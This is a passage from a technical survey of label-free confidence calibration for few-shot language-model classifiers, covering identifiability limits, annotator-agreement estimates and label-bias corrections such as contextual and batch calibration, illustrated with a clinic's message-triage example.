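*Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) partly guards against miscalibration from borrowed temperatures. Temperatures fitted on a separate calibration set improved some decision models but made Jev worse, so its developers replaced any fitted temperature below 1 with 1. The correction can then lower confidence but never raise it. For a clinic that acts on confident answers without review, this prevents the correction from adding overconfidence, the more dangerous mistake, but causes some needless referrals.

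## What unlabelled data can and cannot show

A few-shot user without labels usually has plenty of unlabelled inputs. The clinic receives messages every day and can run its classifier on all of them at little cost. It then has many texts with predicted classes and confidences, but no record of which predictions were right.

Suppose the classifier gives 100 messages a confidence of 0.9, and either 90 or only 60 of these predictions are right. The texts, predictions and confidences are the same in both cases, so a procedure that uses nothing else will return the same corrected confidence. If it returns 0.9, it is 30 points too high when only 60 are right, and if it returns 0.75, it is 15 points off in either case. Collecting 10,000 unlabelled messages would not help, because they too would look the same in both cases.

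Two clinics could receive the same 100 messages, word for word, but need different labels for them. Suppose many of the messages report a mild fever and the classifier calls them routine. At an ordinary practice that is mostly right, but at a clinic for transplant patients, whose drugs suppress the immune system, a mild fever may be urgent. The two clinics could also use the same prompt, if none of its demonstrations mentions a fever.

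### Why the data cannot settle it

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the unavoidable error. The bound applies to a user who has unlabelled inputs and a fixed probe, a small model that predicts from other signals whether an answer is right. Two populations can look identical to this user even though, at a given confidence, accuracy is √δ above a midpoint in one and √δ below it in the other. Any correction that uses only the confidence then has an excess squared error of at least δ in one of the populations. In the example, the midpoint is 0.75 and √δ is 0.15, so δ is 0.0225, which is exactly the excess error of answering 0.75.

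Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a more general result about moving a classifier to a new setting. They assume the user knows exactly how often each input and label occur together in the old setting, and how often each input occurs in the new one. Accuracy in the new setting is identifiable if this knowledge allows only one value for it. They show that, for classifiers in general, this holds exactly when the data and the user's assumptions leave only one possible p(y | x) there, the probability of each class given the input.

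The first half of the proof supposes that only one p(y | x) is possible. The user can then calculate the chance that the classifier is right on each input and average these chances to get its accuracy. The second half supposes that two versions, p and p′, are both possible and differ on some messages. Take a classifier that answers "routine" wherever p makes "urgent" more likely than p′ does, and "urgent" wherever p makes it less likely. Wherever the two versions differ, this classifier is more likely to be wrong under p than under p′. For instance, if 90% of fever messages are urgent under p and 60% under p′, the classifier calls them all routine and is wrong on 90% of them under p and 60% under p′. The same data therefore fit two different error rates, and the user cannot know which is true.

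The proof uses a classifier chosen so that its accuracy differs under p and p′. A particular classifier might have the same accuracy under both, so an assumption about the classifier can replace an assumption about the setting. Most label-free methods for language models assume something about how the model errs.

Garg and colleagues also show that two common assumptions can lead to different answers from the same data. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each class for a given input does not. Under label shift, the proportions of the classes change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Suppose that 20% of a hospital group's messages are urgent, and that 80% of the urgent messages and 20% of the routine ones mention pain. A crude classifier labels any message that mentions pain as urgent. At the clinic, 60% of messages mention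 pain, compared with 32% at the hospital group.

| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent share of messages that mention pain | 50% | 89% |
| Urgent share of the other messages | 6% | 33% |
| Accuracy of the classifier at the clinic | 68% | 80% |

The right confidence for a message that mentions pain is thus 0.50 or 0.89, and the clinic's unlabelled messages fit both equally well.

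Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, prove a similar result for calibration error itself, and it holds even when the user has some labels, as long as these come from one unreliable annotator. Let z be the model's probability that a message is urgent, and m(z) the true share of urgent messages at that probability. The annotator marks a routine message urgent with probability a and an urgent one with probability b, whatever the value of z. The share of messages marked urgent at z is then

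a + (b − a) × m(z)

The user sees this share but not a, b or m(z). Suppose the model's probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and compare two cases:

| | Less reliable annotator | More reliable annotator |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| True share urgent, m(z) | 0.25 + 0.5z | 0.3125 + 0.375z |
| Share marked urgent | 0.35 + 0.3z | 0.35 + 0.3z |
| Calibration error | 1/8 | 5/32 |

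Both columns' values give the same share marked urgent, 0.35 + 0.3z, so the annotator's marks look the same in both cases. The calibration gap at z, which is the distance between m(z) and z, is 0.5 × |0.5 − z| with the less reliable annotator and 0.625 × |0.5 − z| with the more reliable one. The average of |0.5 − z| over evenly spread probabilities is 0.25, so the calibration errors are 0.125 and 0.15625. More messages from the same annotator would give a more precise estimate of 0.35 + 0.3z but would never distinguish the two cases.

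### Proving miscalibration without labels

Unlabelled answers can sometimes prove that a model is miscalibrated, but they can never prove that it is calibrated. Suppose the clinic asks of every message "Is this urgent?" and, in a separate request, "Is this not urgent?". The model's probability of "yes" averages 0.5 for one question and 0.7 for the other. If the model were calibrated on both questions, these averages would equal the true shares of urgent and non-urgent messages, which add up to 1. The averages add up to 1.2, so their errors total at least 0.2, whatever the labels are. Without labels, the clinic can't tell which question the model answers badly.

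*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) derives the largest lower bounds of this kind that the answers can support. Such bounds are useful for models like Jev, the decision model described earlier, whose probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels added up to 1.14 on average when users asked about the labels one at a time. In a preregistered study of four predictors on two datasets, Kato found positive lower bounds on calibration error, ranging from 0.029 to 0.194, in all seven predictor-dataset pairs that passed the pilot stage.

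A contradiction on a single message does not prove that the model is miscalibrated. Suppose half the messages are urgent, and the model answers the first question with 1 or 0 and is always right, but answers the second with 0.5 every time. The two probabilities add up to 1.5 or 0.5 on each message, yet both sets of answers are calibrated. Consistent answers do not prove calibration either. A model that always answers 0.9 to one question and 0.1 to the other never contradicts itself, whether 90% or 60% of its predictions are right. Kato therefore reads a bound of zero only as "not refuted". The clinic's class probabilities are normalised to add up to 1, so they would always pass this check.

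### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Unlabelled data can yield an estimate of accuracy if we add an assumption. The simplest is that the model is calibrated, so that its accuracy equals its mean confidence, but calibration is what the clinic wants to check. Garg and colleagues instead assume that a confidence threshold carries over from one setting to another. Using labelled data from the old setting, they choose the threshold so that the share of predictions below it equals the share that are wrong. The share of predictions below the same threshold in the new setting is the estimated error rate. If 28% of the hospital group's predictions are wrong, the threshold is set so that 28% of its predictions fall below it. If 35% of the clinic's predictions fall below that threshold, the clinic's estimated accuracy is 65%.

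In tests on image and text classifiers, these estimates were usually within about 6 percentage points of the true accuracy. They were worse when the classes in the new setting contained kinds of image absent from the training data. On four such benchmarks, the average error was between 7 and 18 points.

Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, estimated the accuracy of few-shot prompts from unlabelled inputs. They ran each prompt on the inputs, sorted the confidences and recorded the values at evenly spaced percentiles. They then trained a small model to predict accuracy from these values, using other datasets with known accuracy. They tested the method with four base models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and 91 question-answering datasets, grouped into 12 settings.

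On average, the estimates were as good as labelling 40 test examples per task. They matched 128 labels in the two best settings and at least 16 in 10 of the 12. The small model beat every simpler method in 8 settings. But on one group of multiple-choice tasks with LLaMA-13B, its best version was off by 11 points on average, while mean confidence was off by 8.6. The threshold method of Garg and colleagues was off by 20 to 38 points, so its success with trained classifiers did not carry over to few-shot prompts. Fu and colleagues did not test instruction-tuned models, and their base models are now old, so the figures may not hold for the models a clinic would use today.

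An estimate of accuracy is enough to set a temperature, as the previous section showed. For the clinic's classifier, an estimate 5 points too high gives a temperature of about 1.5, and one 5 points too low gives about 2.7. Either would cut ECE from 0.11 to about 0.05. An estimate 11 points too high would equal the classifier's mean confidence of 0.83, so the clinic would leave the temperature unchanged.

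### Combining unreliable annotators

Several unreliable annotators can sometimes replace a reliable one, because the way they agree reveals how accurate they are. The clinic might ask three receptionists, or three language models, to sort its messages. Count "urgent" as +1 and "routine" as −1, and let r = 2 × accuracy − 1 for each annotator. If the annotators make their mistakes independently and are equally accurate on both classes, the average product of two annotators' answers is r₁r₂. Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data*, use this to solve for each accuracy from three such averages:

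r₁ = √(E₁₂ × E₁₃ / E₂₃)

Here E₁₂ is the average product for annotators 1 and 2, which equals 2 × their rate of agreement − 1. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of messages, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The average products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so r₁ is 0.8 and annotator 1 is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for annotator 2 and 70% for annotator 3.

Two annotators are not enough on their own to estimate accuracy without labels. If half the messages are urgent, a pair with accuracies of 80% and 70% agrees on 62% of all messages, and so does a pair with 90% and 65%. Hanada and Futami show that two are enough if the user also splits the messages into a high-score and a low-score group, and the true share of urgent messages differs between the groups. In each group, the user counts how often each annotator labels a message urgent and how often both do. These six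 counts determine six unknowns, the share of urgent messages in each group and two error rates per annotator, but leave no spare count to test the assumptions. With three or more annotators, the groups are unnecessary.

A user who knows an annotator's error rates can estimate the model's calibration from the annotations. Suppose an annotator marks 10% of routine messages and 80% of urgent ones as urgent. Among messages to which the model gives a 0.9 probability of being urgent, the annotator marks 59% as urgent. The true share is then (0.59 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.70, so the model's probability is 20 percentage points too high. Without correcting for the annotator's errors, the gap would appear to be 31 points.

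Hanada and Futami tested the correction with two to four simulated annotators on census income data. Platt scaling fitted to the corrected labels cut ECE from 6.6 to 2.4 points, while fitting it to the raw annotations raised ECE to 12.3. On medical survey data, however, temperature scaling with corrected labels raised ECE from 10.7 to 12.1. In a test with real human labels for photographs of animals and vehicles, recalibrating to the raw labels cut the error measured against those labels from 2.8 to 0.5 points but increased the error against the reference labels.

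These methods need conditional independence. Among messages that are truly urgent, and likewise among those that are truly routine, one annotator's mistake must not make another's more or less likely. The simulated annotators met this condition by design, but language models often do not. Suppose three models are all wrong on the same 25% of messages, and each is wrong alone on another 5%. Every pair then agrees on 90% of messages, all three averages are 0.8, and the formula gives each model an accuracy of 95%, when it is actually 70%.

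Shared errors on this scale are realistic. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes (2026)* reports that all nine language models on a panel were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)* found that when several models got a question wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)*, more accurate models share more of their errors, so replacing the annotators with better models may make the assumption less true.

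Chen, Cohen-Wang and their co-authors show that ignoring dependencies between annotators leaves a bias that more unlabelled data do not remove. The bias grows with the number of dependent pairs relative to the number of annotators. Taking the median estimate over many trios of annotators removes it if few enough pairs are dependent. In their case study, the median raised the F1 score of the resulting labels from 64.8 to 68.1, but the same amount of labelled data gave 71.8. The bias is harder to remove when a whole panel of language models shares errors, because few trios are free of dependence.

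### Four assumptions behind label-free calibration

Methods that correct a language model's confidence without target labels have to choose between cases that look identical. They do so by adding at least one of these assumptions:

1. The error is a bias towards some classes.
2. Repeated answers agree when they are right.
3. Another model is a trustworthy reference.
4. The demonstrations, or patterns learned on other tasks, show how the model errs here.

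A bias towards some classes is often visible without labels, for example when the model gives "urgent" a higher probability than "routine" even for a meaningless input such as "N/A". Removing this bias does not correct other errors. Suppose the classifier calls 50 messages urgent and 50 routine, always with confidence 0.9, and is right about 60% of each group. Then 30 of the messages it calls urgent and 20 of those it calls routine are actually urgent. The classifier therefore predicts the right number of urgent messages, 50, and its average probability of "urgent" is 0.5. It has no class bias to remove, but its confidence is 30 percentage points too high.

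*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs (2026)* uses agreement between repeated answers as a proxy for correctness, and reports that the two are correlated across 36 combinations of model and dataset. The assumption fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. At the transplant clinic, a model could wrongly label a fever message "routine" in all 20 samples.

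Using a second model as a reference for calibration raises the question of whether that model is itself calibrated. *Calibration without Ground Truth (2026)* improves a model's confidence estimates using a second model that is at least approximately calibrated. It recommends the method only when prior knowledge or an empirical check, such as a small labelled set, supports the choice of reference. In *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe the same dependence on a second model in a related technique, which counts a prediction as wrong when a "check" model disagrees with it. If the check model makes similar mistakes to the original, the technique overestimates accuracy. They therefore train a group of models to disagree with the original on the predictions that look wrong.

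Unlike the other sources of evidence, demonstrations come with labels. A classifier that is right 90% of the time gets at most one of eight demonstrations wrong in about 81% of cases, compared with 11% for one that is right 60% of the time. Eight labels can therefore distinguish these two classifiers fairly well, but only if the model predicts each demonstration without seeing its label and the demonstrations resemble the clinic's messages. For example, demonstrations that never mention a fever can't show whether the model makes mistakes on messages that do.

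Patterns from other tasks can replace labels, as they did for Fu and colleagues. Dey and colleagues train a probe on labelled data from other tasks, run it on unlabelled prompts from the target task, and fit the model's confidence to the probe's predictions. The probe's mistakes don't matter if they cancel out among answers with the same confidence, but if its predictions are consistently 10 points too high, more unlabelled prompts will not remove the error. The probe also can't be used to check a correction, because the corrected confidence can match the probe's predictions perfectly and still be wrong. Dey and colleagues therefore use labels from the target task to decide whether to adopt a correction.

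## Correcting a model's bias towards some labels

A few-shot prompt can bias a model towards one label regardless of the input. If the clinic's classifier favours "urgent" whatever the message, the clinic can estimate this bias without labels and remove it from every prediction. Since 2021, researchers have published many such corrections under the name "calibration". They designed them to increase accuracy rather than to make confidence match accuracy, and a correction can achieve either aim while harming the other.

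### Where label bias comes from

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed in *Calibrate Before Use* that GPT-3 was an unstable few-shot classifier. The accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter version ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending on the order of the same four film reviews used as demonstrations. They traced the instability to three biases.

Majority label bias is a preference for labels that appear often in the prompt. When GPT-3 had to fill in a missing fact, such as where someone was born, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, although only 24.7% should have. Recency bias is a preference for labels near the end of the prompt. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, GPT-3 called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. Common token bias is a preference for words that appear often in the model's training text. On a balanced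 set of articles about 14 topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Zhao and colleagues found that these biases mostly shift all the probabilities in the same direction. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave both good and bad reviews a high probability of "positive", so a threshold of 0.5 produced many false positives. With the threshold raised to 0.68, the same probabilities gave 94% accuracy.

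Newer evidence only partly supports the third bias. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) tested two ordinary language models and three diffusion models, which start from a blank answer and fill it in over several steps. Each had 8 to 9 billion parameters. Although positive and negative demonstrations alternated in equal numbers, the models often gave one label to nearly every input. With "circle" and "square" as the label words, all five answered "circle" almost every time. In 33 of 45 such cases, the model already favoured the same label with no demonstrations in the prompt. But where one label word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other in ordinary text, the models favoured the more common word in only 7 of 14 cases. A clinic therefore can't predict the bias from how common "urgent" and "routine" are, and has to measure it on the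 model itself.

### Contextual calibration

To measure the lean, Zhao and colleagues put "N/A" in place of the message, as described earlier. An unbiased model with two classes should then answer 0.5 and 0.5, so they divide by whatever it answers instead:

corrected p(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) / p(y | "N/A")

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be divided by their sum.

Suppose the classifier gives a message probabilities of 0.7 for "urgent" and 0.3 for "routine", and gives the content-free input "N/A" 0.8 and 0.2. Dividing the message's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875 and 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. Dividing each result by their sum, 2.375, gives corrected probabilities of 0.37 for "urgent" and 0.63 for "routine". The prediction changes from "urgent" to "routine" because the classifier gave "urgent" a lower probability for the message than for "N/A".

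In log-odds, the same step is a subtraction. The log-odds of "urgent" are 0.85 for the message and 1.39 for "N/A", so the corrected log-odds are −0.54. The formula adds a fixed offset for each class, as vector scaling can. Vector scaling learns its offsets from labelled cases, whereas contextual calibration chooses them so that an empty input gets equal probabilities.

The method greatly improved the accuracy of 2021 models on some tasks. With four demonstrations, it raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 on news topics from 61.0% to 85.9%. Its accuracy on news topics was close to that of the best class weights Zhao and colleagues could find with a labelled validation set. It made little difference where GPT-3 was already accurate. On film reviews with eight demonstrations, accuracy went from 95.6% to 95.3%.

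Zhao and colleagues' formula passes the divided scores through a softmax instead of dividing them by their sum. Both operations keep the order of the scores, so the predicted class is the same, but the confidence differs. For a message with raw probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and the same "N/A" result, dividing by the sum gives a confidence of 0.96 and the softmax gives 0.77. The difference did not matter to Zhao and colleagues, who needed only the top class. A clinic that acts on the confidence would have to choose between the two methods, and it could not use the accuracy results to do so, because accuracy is the same with both.

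### Other estimates of the same bias

Later methods still divide the model's label probabilities by an estimate of its bias, but they estimate the bias differently. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) found that "N/A" is not neutral, since dividing by the "N/A" result on sentiment tasks tilted the base model GPT-J towards "positive". Using "N/A" also misses any bias that comes from the task's own vocabulary. For example, medical descriptions mostly concern people with health problems, so a model may associate their ordinary words with "sick" more than "healthy", whatever a given description says. In a task of detecting hate speech in tweets, GPT-J had no preference between "hate" and "neutral" when the input was random English words, but gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when the input was random words from the tweets.

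Their domain-context calibration collects the words of the unlabelled inputs and draws random ones until it has a text of average length. It repeats this M times (20 in their tests) and averages the model's predictions:

b(y) = (1/M) Σⱼ p(y | random textⱼ)

corrected p(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) / b(y)

Domain-context calibration assumes that jumbled words hold no evidence about the class. On three tweet datasets, the largest GPT-3 reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores of the classes) of 47.4 without correction, 49.8 with contextual calibration and 61.8 with domain-context calibration. A clinic might doubt the assumption, because if most messages that mention chest pain are urgent, the words "chest" and "pain" are evidence, and the method would discount them along with the bias.

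Artificial inputs fail in another way when the task compares two texts. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, describe a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", the two match, and the model leans towards "yes". Batch calibration uses real inputs instead. It takes M unlabelled inputs and subtracts the average log-probability of each class:

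corrected score(y | x) = log p(y | x) − (1/M) Σᵢ log p(y | xᵢ)

A clinic could start with a small batch and update the average as new inputs arrive. With one demonstration, the method had the highest average result over 13 tasks for two versions of Google's PaLM 2. The subtraction makes sense only if a fair model would favour each class equally over the batch, which is roughly true when the classes are equally common.

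*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) needs no inputs from the user, because the model writes them. After the demonstrations, the model continues with new examples in the same style. The method has it write 100 of these, classifies each one and averages the class probabilities to get p(y), the share of each class in the model's own picture of the task. Bayes' rule then gives

q(y | x) ∝ [q(y) / p(y)] × p(y | x)

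where q stands for the true probabilities and p for the model's. The rule is exact under label shift, when the model is wrong only about how common the classes are.

As evidence for label shift, the paper reports that GPT2-XL ranked positive film reviews above negative ones with an AUROC typically above 0.95, regardless of how the demonstrations were ordered, while its F1 hardly reached 0.8. This supports the idea that moving the threshold would help, but it does not show that the model represents each class accurately, because AUROC depends only on how the reviews are ranked.

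*Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) looks at how the bias builds up along the prompt. Before each demonstration's label, the model has some expectation of what the label will be. The method records a surprise value for every class c:

s(c) = −log p(c) if c is the demonstration's label, and log p(c) if it is not

If the model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.2 and the demonstration's label is "urgent", the surprise values are 1.61 for urgent and −0.22 for routine. A small neural network, a gated recurrent unit, reads these values in order and outputs an adjustment for each class. The method assumes that how much demonstrations shift the model's expectations depends on how surprising they were. The network also needs training, so the adjustment depends on its training data as well as on the prompt.

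| Method | How it estimates the bias | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | Prediction for "N/A" | The model has no reason to link "N/A" to a class |
| Domain-context | Average prediction for jumbled words from the task | The words on their own are no evidence |
| Batch | Average prediction for real, unlabelled inputs | The classes are about equally common in the batch |
| Generative | Average prediction for inputs the model writes | The model errs only about how common the classes are |
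| Surprise | A trained network reads the surprise at each demonstration | Surprise determines how far the prompt moves the model |

### Accuracy and calibration

Zhao and colleagues compare their method to zeroing a scale before use. In a footnote, they distinguish this goal from statistical calibration, which means matching confidence to accuracy. Later papers also use the word "calibration" but mostly leave out this distinction. Fei and colleagues and *Generative Calibration* score their methods by macro-F1, which depends only on the predicted classes and not on the model's confidence in them.

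A class offset does improve calibration when label bias is the model's only error and the classes are equally common. The 0.37 in the example above would then be the true probability of urgency. But an offset doesn't change the spread of the log-odds. The classifier described earlier, which preferred neither class and was right 60% of the time at a confidence of 0.9, would therefore still have a confidence of 0.9.

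The only ECE measurement for this kind of method in the studies here points the same way. Jang and colleagues proposed in-context calibration in 2024, which estimates the bias from the demonstrations themselves. When Dhar and colleagues tested it in October 2026, the average smooth ECE of Phi-4-mini-instruct rose from 25.7 to 27.8 points. The rise is about as large as the standard deviation between their runs, so it may be chance, but there is no sign of an improvement.

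### Why an offset cannot turn the decision boundary

Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, prove that these corrections are limited even as a way to raise accuracy. Their proof starts from Bayes' rule. With q for the true probabilities and p for the model's, as before,

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × [q(x | y) / p(x | y)] × [q(y) / p(y)]

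The first bracket is the model's error about what messages in a class look like, and the second is its error about how common the class is. In log-odds of urgent against routine, this becomes

true log-odds = model's log-odds + D(x) + B

The first bracket gives D(x), which varies between messages, and the second gives B, which is the same for every message. Contextual, domain-context and batch calibration all set D(x) to zero and estimate B. They then predict "urgent" when the model's log-odds exceed −B instead of 0, so they differ only in where they put the threshold. Generative calibration has the same form. Surprise calibration computes its adjustment from the demonstrations alone, so all messages classified with the same prompt get the same shift.

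Zhou and colleagues describe contextual calibration as a rotation of the boundary, which is equivalent to a shift in log scores. They plot the score of one class against the score of the other, where the boundary is the line p₀ = αp₁ and changing α tilts the line. Taking logarithms gives log p₀ − log p₁ = log α, so changing α shifts the boundary. Since α is always positive, the tilt can never swap the classes on the two sides.

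Shifting a model's probabilities can't correct a wrong ranking. If the model tends to give routine messages a higher probability of "urgent" than urgent ones, no threshold separates them properly. Gundem and colleagues illustrate this with a two-class model that is right 30% of the time. The best shift raises its accuracy to 50%, which is no better than guessing, while reversing its ranking raises it to 80%.

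Their alternative, supervised calibration, gives each class a slope as well as an offset:

corrected log-odds = w × model's log-odds + b

A negative w reverses the model's judgement. With two classes the formula is ordinary Platt scaling, and the new part is where the labels come from. The method takes some demonstrations out of the prompt, has the model predict their labels from the rest, and repeats this with other choices and orders. With four demonstrations, there are 12 ordered ways to put two in the prompt, and each leaves two to predict, which gives 24 labelled predictions. These come from only four labelled examples, though, so fitting w and b without constraints would overfit. Gundem and colleagues therefore keep w and b close to the values that leave the model's probabilities unchanged if it predicted the held-out demonstrations well, and allow a full reversal only if it got fewer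 than half of them right. They also penalise values that give the same text different probabilities under different prompts.

These are the average macro-F1 scores over nine datasets with eight demonstrations:

| Model | No correction | Contextual | Domain-context | Batch | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 47.0 | 53.9 | 50.3 | 60.9 | 69.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 60.8 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 60.5 | 68.7 |
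| Mistral 7B | 61.9 | 53.7 | 54.5 | 60.2 | 72.8 |

All three are post-trained models. For two of them, contextual and domain-context calibration lowered the average score by about 7 or 8 points compared with no correction, and batch calibration did not improve it. On the hate-speech tweets, Qwen2 without correction scored 38.01 in all five runs, which is the score for giving every tweet the more common label. With contextual calibration, it scored 27.89 in all five, which is the score for giving every tweet the rarer label.

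On film reviews with five grades, supervised calibration raised Qwen2's accuracy from 24% to 44%. It learned a slope of −0.19 between "negative" and "very negative", so it did reverse the model there. Part of its advantage comes from better offsets, because a version with the slope w fixed at 1 also beat the other methods. With four demonstrations, it took 23 to 135 seconds for 256 inputs, depending on how many prompts it averaged over, compared with about 10.5 seconds for the other methods. Its probabilities may also be better calibrated, since the fit minimises the negative log-likelihood, but Gundem and colleagues compare macro-F1 and accuracy, which don't measure calibration.

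### The rare-class failure

The formula in *Generative Calibration* contains q(y), the true share of each class. The paper notes that q(y) is hard to estimate from a few demonstrations and that earlier methods typically assume equal shares. It does the same, because two standard estimators proved so unstable that they gave worse results than no correction. The assumption is harmless on the balanced benchmarks that researchers usually use to test these methods, but it is false for a clinic's inbox, where urgent messages are rare.

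Take the calibrated model from the earlier cost example, which gives 20 of 100 messages a 0.20 probability of being urgent and the other 80 a probability of 0.0125. The average over the batch is 0.05, which is correct. A simplified form of batch calibration divides each probability by its batch average:

(0.20 / 0.05) / (0.20 / 0.05 + 0.80 / 0.95) = 4 / 4.84 = 0.83

The method has turned a correct 0.20 into 0.83, and the same calculation turns the 0.0125 into 0.19. It has corrected for the rarity of urgent messages as if it were a bias against the word "urgent". Accuracy falls from 95% to 83%, and ECE rises from 0 to 0.27. Under the clinic's escalation threshold of 0.1, all 100 messages now go to a doctor, at a cost of 95 instead of 25. Zhou and colleagues' own version, which averages log-probabilities, does worse here, turning the 0.20 into 0.92.

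The other methods can fail in the same way. If a model has learned that few patient messages are urgent and gives "urgent" a probability of 0.05 when the input is "N/A", contextual calibration also produces 0.83.

Putting the true shares back into the formula fixes this. If the clinic's records show that 5% of its messages are urgent, it multiplies the corrected score for "urgent" by 0.05 and the one for "routine" by 0.95, and the 0.83 returns to 0.20. The historical rate in the stock-market correction described earlier serves the same purpose. The records must be roughly accurate, since a recorded share of 10% would give 0.35 instead of 0.20. A few-shot user who does not know the true shares cannot tell from the model's average whether it reflects a bias or the actual mix of messages.

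### Tests on newer models and harder tasks

Guo and Yuan's experiments suit batch calibration because their test inputs are split evenly between two classes. With eight demonstrations, 45 of 86 combinations of model and label words collapsed, meaning the model gave one label to at least 80% of the inputs. Batch calibration restored balance in all 45 and accuracy in 36. In the other nine, the scores no longer held any information about the input, so the balanced predictions were only guesses. Contextual calibration repaired only 16 and unbalanced 2 of the 41 combinations that had not collapsed.

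Whether contextual calibration works depends on how much of the model's bias appears on an empty input. Among the 38 most severe collapses, it never worked when less than 55% of the total bias appeared on an empty input. When the share was 80% or more, it worked in four cases out of five. The rest of the bias appears only when the model reads a real input, and batch calibration captures it by averaging over real inputs. In diffusion models, even a good estimate of the bias is hard to apply. When Guo and Yuan inserted a contextual correction into the steps by which these models fill in an answer, it repaired only 4 of 96 combinations. They regard batch calibration as a way to locate the bias, not a method to deploy, because it needs the whole test batch.

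Fault diagnosis gave a much poorer result. Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, asked two open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small-22B, whether five lines from a computer log indicated a fault. Half of the cases did. They counted a set-up as skewed if the model reported a fault in more than 85% or fewer than 15% of cases:

| Prompt | No correction | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
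| No demonstrations | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Two fixed demonstrations | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Three similar past cases with labels | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Batch calibration's failure to remove the skew is surprising, because the method sets the batch's average log-odds to zero. If Patel and colleagues averaged over the same cases they scored, a strong skew could remain only where a few extreme scores pulled the average far from the typical score. Choosing demonstrations that resemble each case removed the skew entirely, which no fixed offset did, but it requires a store of labelled cases.

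A third test uses classes with a natural order, such as grades from very negative to very positive. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) numbered the grades from 1 to 5, then reversed the numbering. Ten recent models changed between 8.5% (GPT-5.4) and 19.5% of their verdicts, so models newer than GPT-3 are still sensitive to the prompt. Moving the demonstrations had larger effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict on 61.5% of the texts when the demonstrations came after the text or on both sides of it.

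Contextual calibration lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 2.9 points and raised the share of changed verdicts by 3.3 points, averaged over five datasets. An offset can compensate if the model chooses the answer "5" too often, but it can't help if reversing the scale changes how the model interprets a particular text. Reducing the scale from five grades to two cut the share of changed verdicts by 17.3 points, more than any correction Wang and colleagues applied to the model's scores.

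## Unlabelled comparisons and agreement between answers

A class offset moves every message's log-odds by the same amount, so it cannot lower the confidence of an unreliable prediction without also changing reliable ones. Other label-free methods try to distinguish the two by changing something that should not affect the answer, such as the other texts in the prompt or the order of the demonstrations. If the probabilities vary widely between versions of the prompt, averaging them gives a lower confidence. A related group of methods samples several answers to the same question and uses the share that agree as the estimated probability that the answer is correct.

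### Comparing a text with unlabelled companions

In October 2024, researchers at Meta proposed comparative inference in *Calibrate to Discriminate*. They hypothesize that indiscriminate miscalibration comes from giving the model one text at a time, so its probabilities lack a common scale. A prediction with a confidence of 0.9 for one message may then be no more likely to be correct than one with 0.7 for another.

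Their prompt therefore lists the text to classify alongside two other texts from the task. For the clinic, it could look like this:

```
A patient message can be one of two types: urgent, routine.

Message 1: I started the new tablets on Monday and now my lips are swelling.
Message 2: Could you post me a copy of my vaccination record?
Message 3: My knee still aches a little after a long walk on Sunday.

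By comparing them, the most suitable types for these 3 messages are:
```

Message 1 is the target, which the clinic wants to classify. The other two are unlabelled companions. For the researchers, the main point of "comparing" is that the model sees several unlabelled texts and labels them together. The model is not being asked to rank the messages by urgency, which could change the task.

The target comes first because a language model writes its answers in order. For two texts,

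p(y₁, y₂ | x₁, x₂) = p(y₁ | x₁, x₂) × p(y₂ | x₁, x₂, y₁)

The label for the second text depends on the label the model has just given the first, so a mistake can carry over. On TREC, a dataset of questions classified by type, the models did worse on the second and third texts than on the first when the prompt had no demonstrations. The researchers therefore use only the probabilities of the first label. Classifying all three texts takes three prompts, each with a different text first.

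Any particular pair of companions can also push the answer one way. Next to two messages about chest pain, swollen lips may look less urgent than they do next to two requests for paperwork. Ideally the model would see the target beside every text available, but the prompt would be too long. The researchers relate this ideal to what the model returns with companion set j:

p(y | x, all texts) ≈ p(y | x, set j) + εⱼ

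Here εⱼ is the bias that set j introduces. They assume that these biases average out to zero over many sets, so that the mean over J sets approximates the ideal:

p(y | x, all texts) ≈ (1/J) Σⱼ p(y | x, set j)

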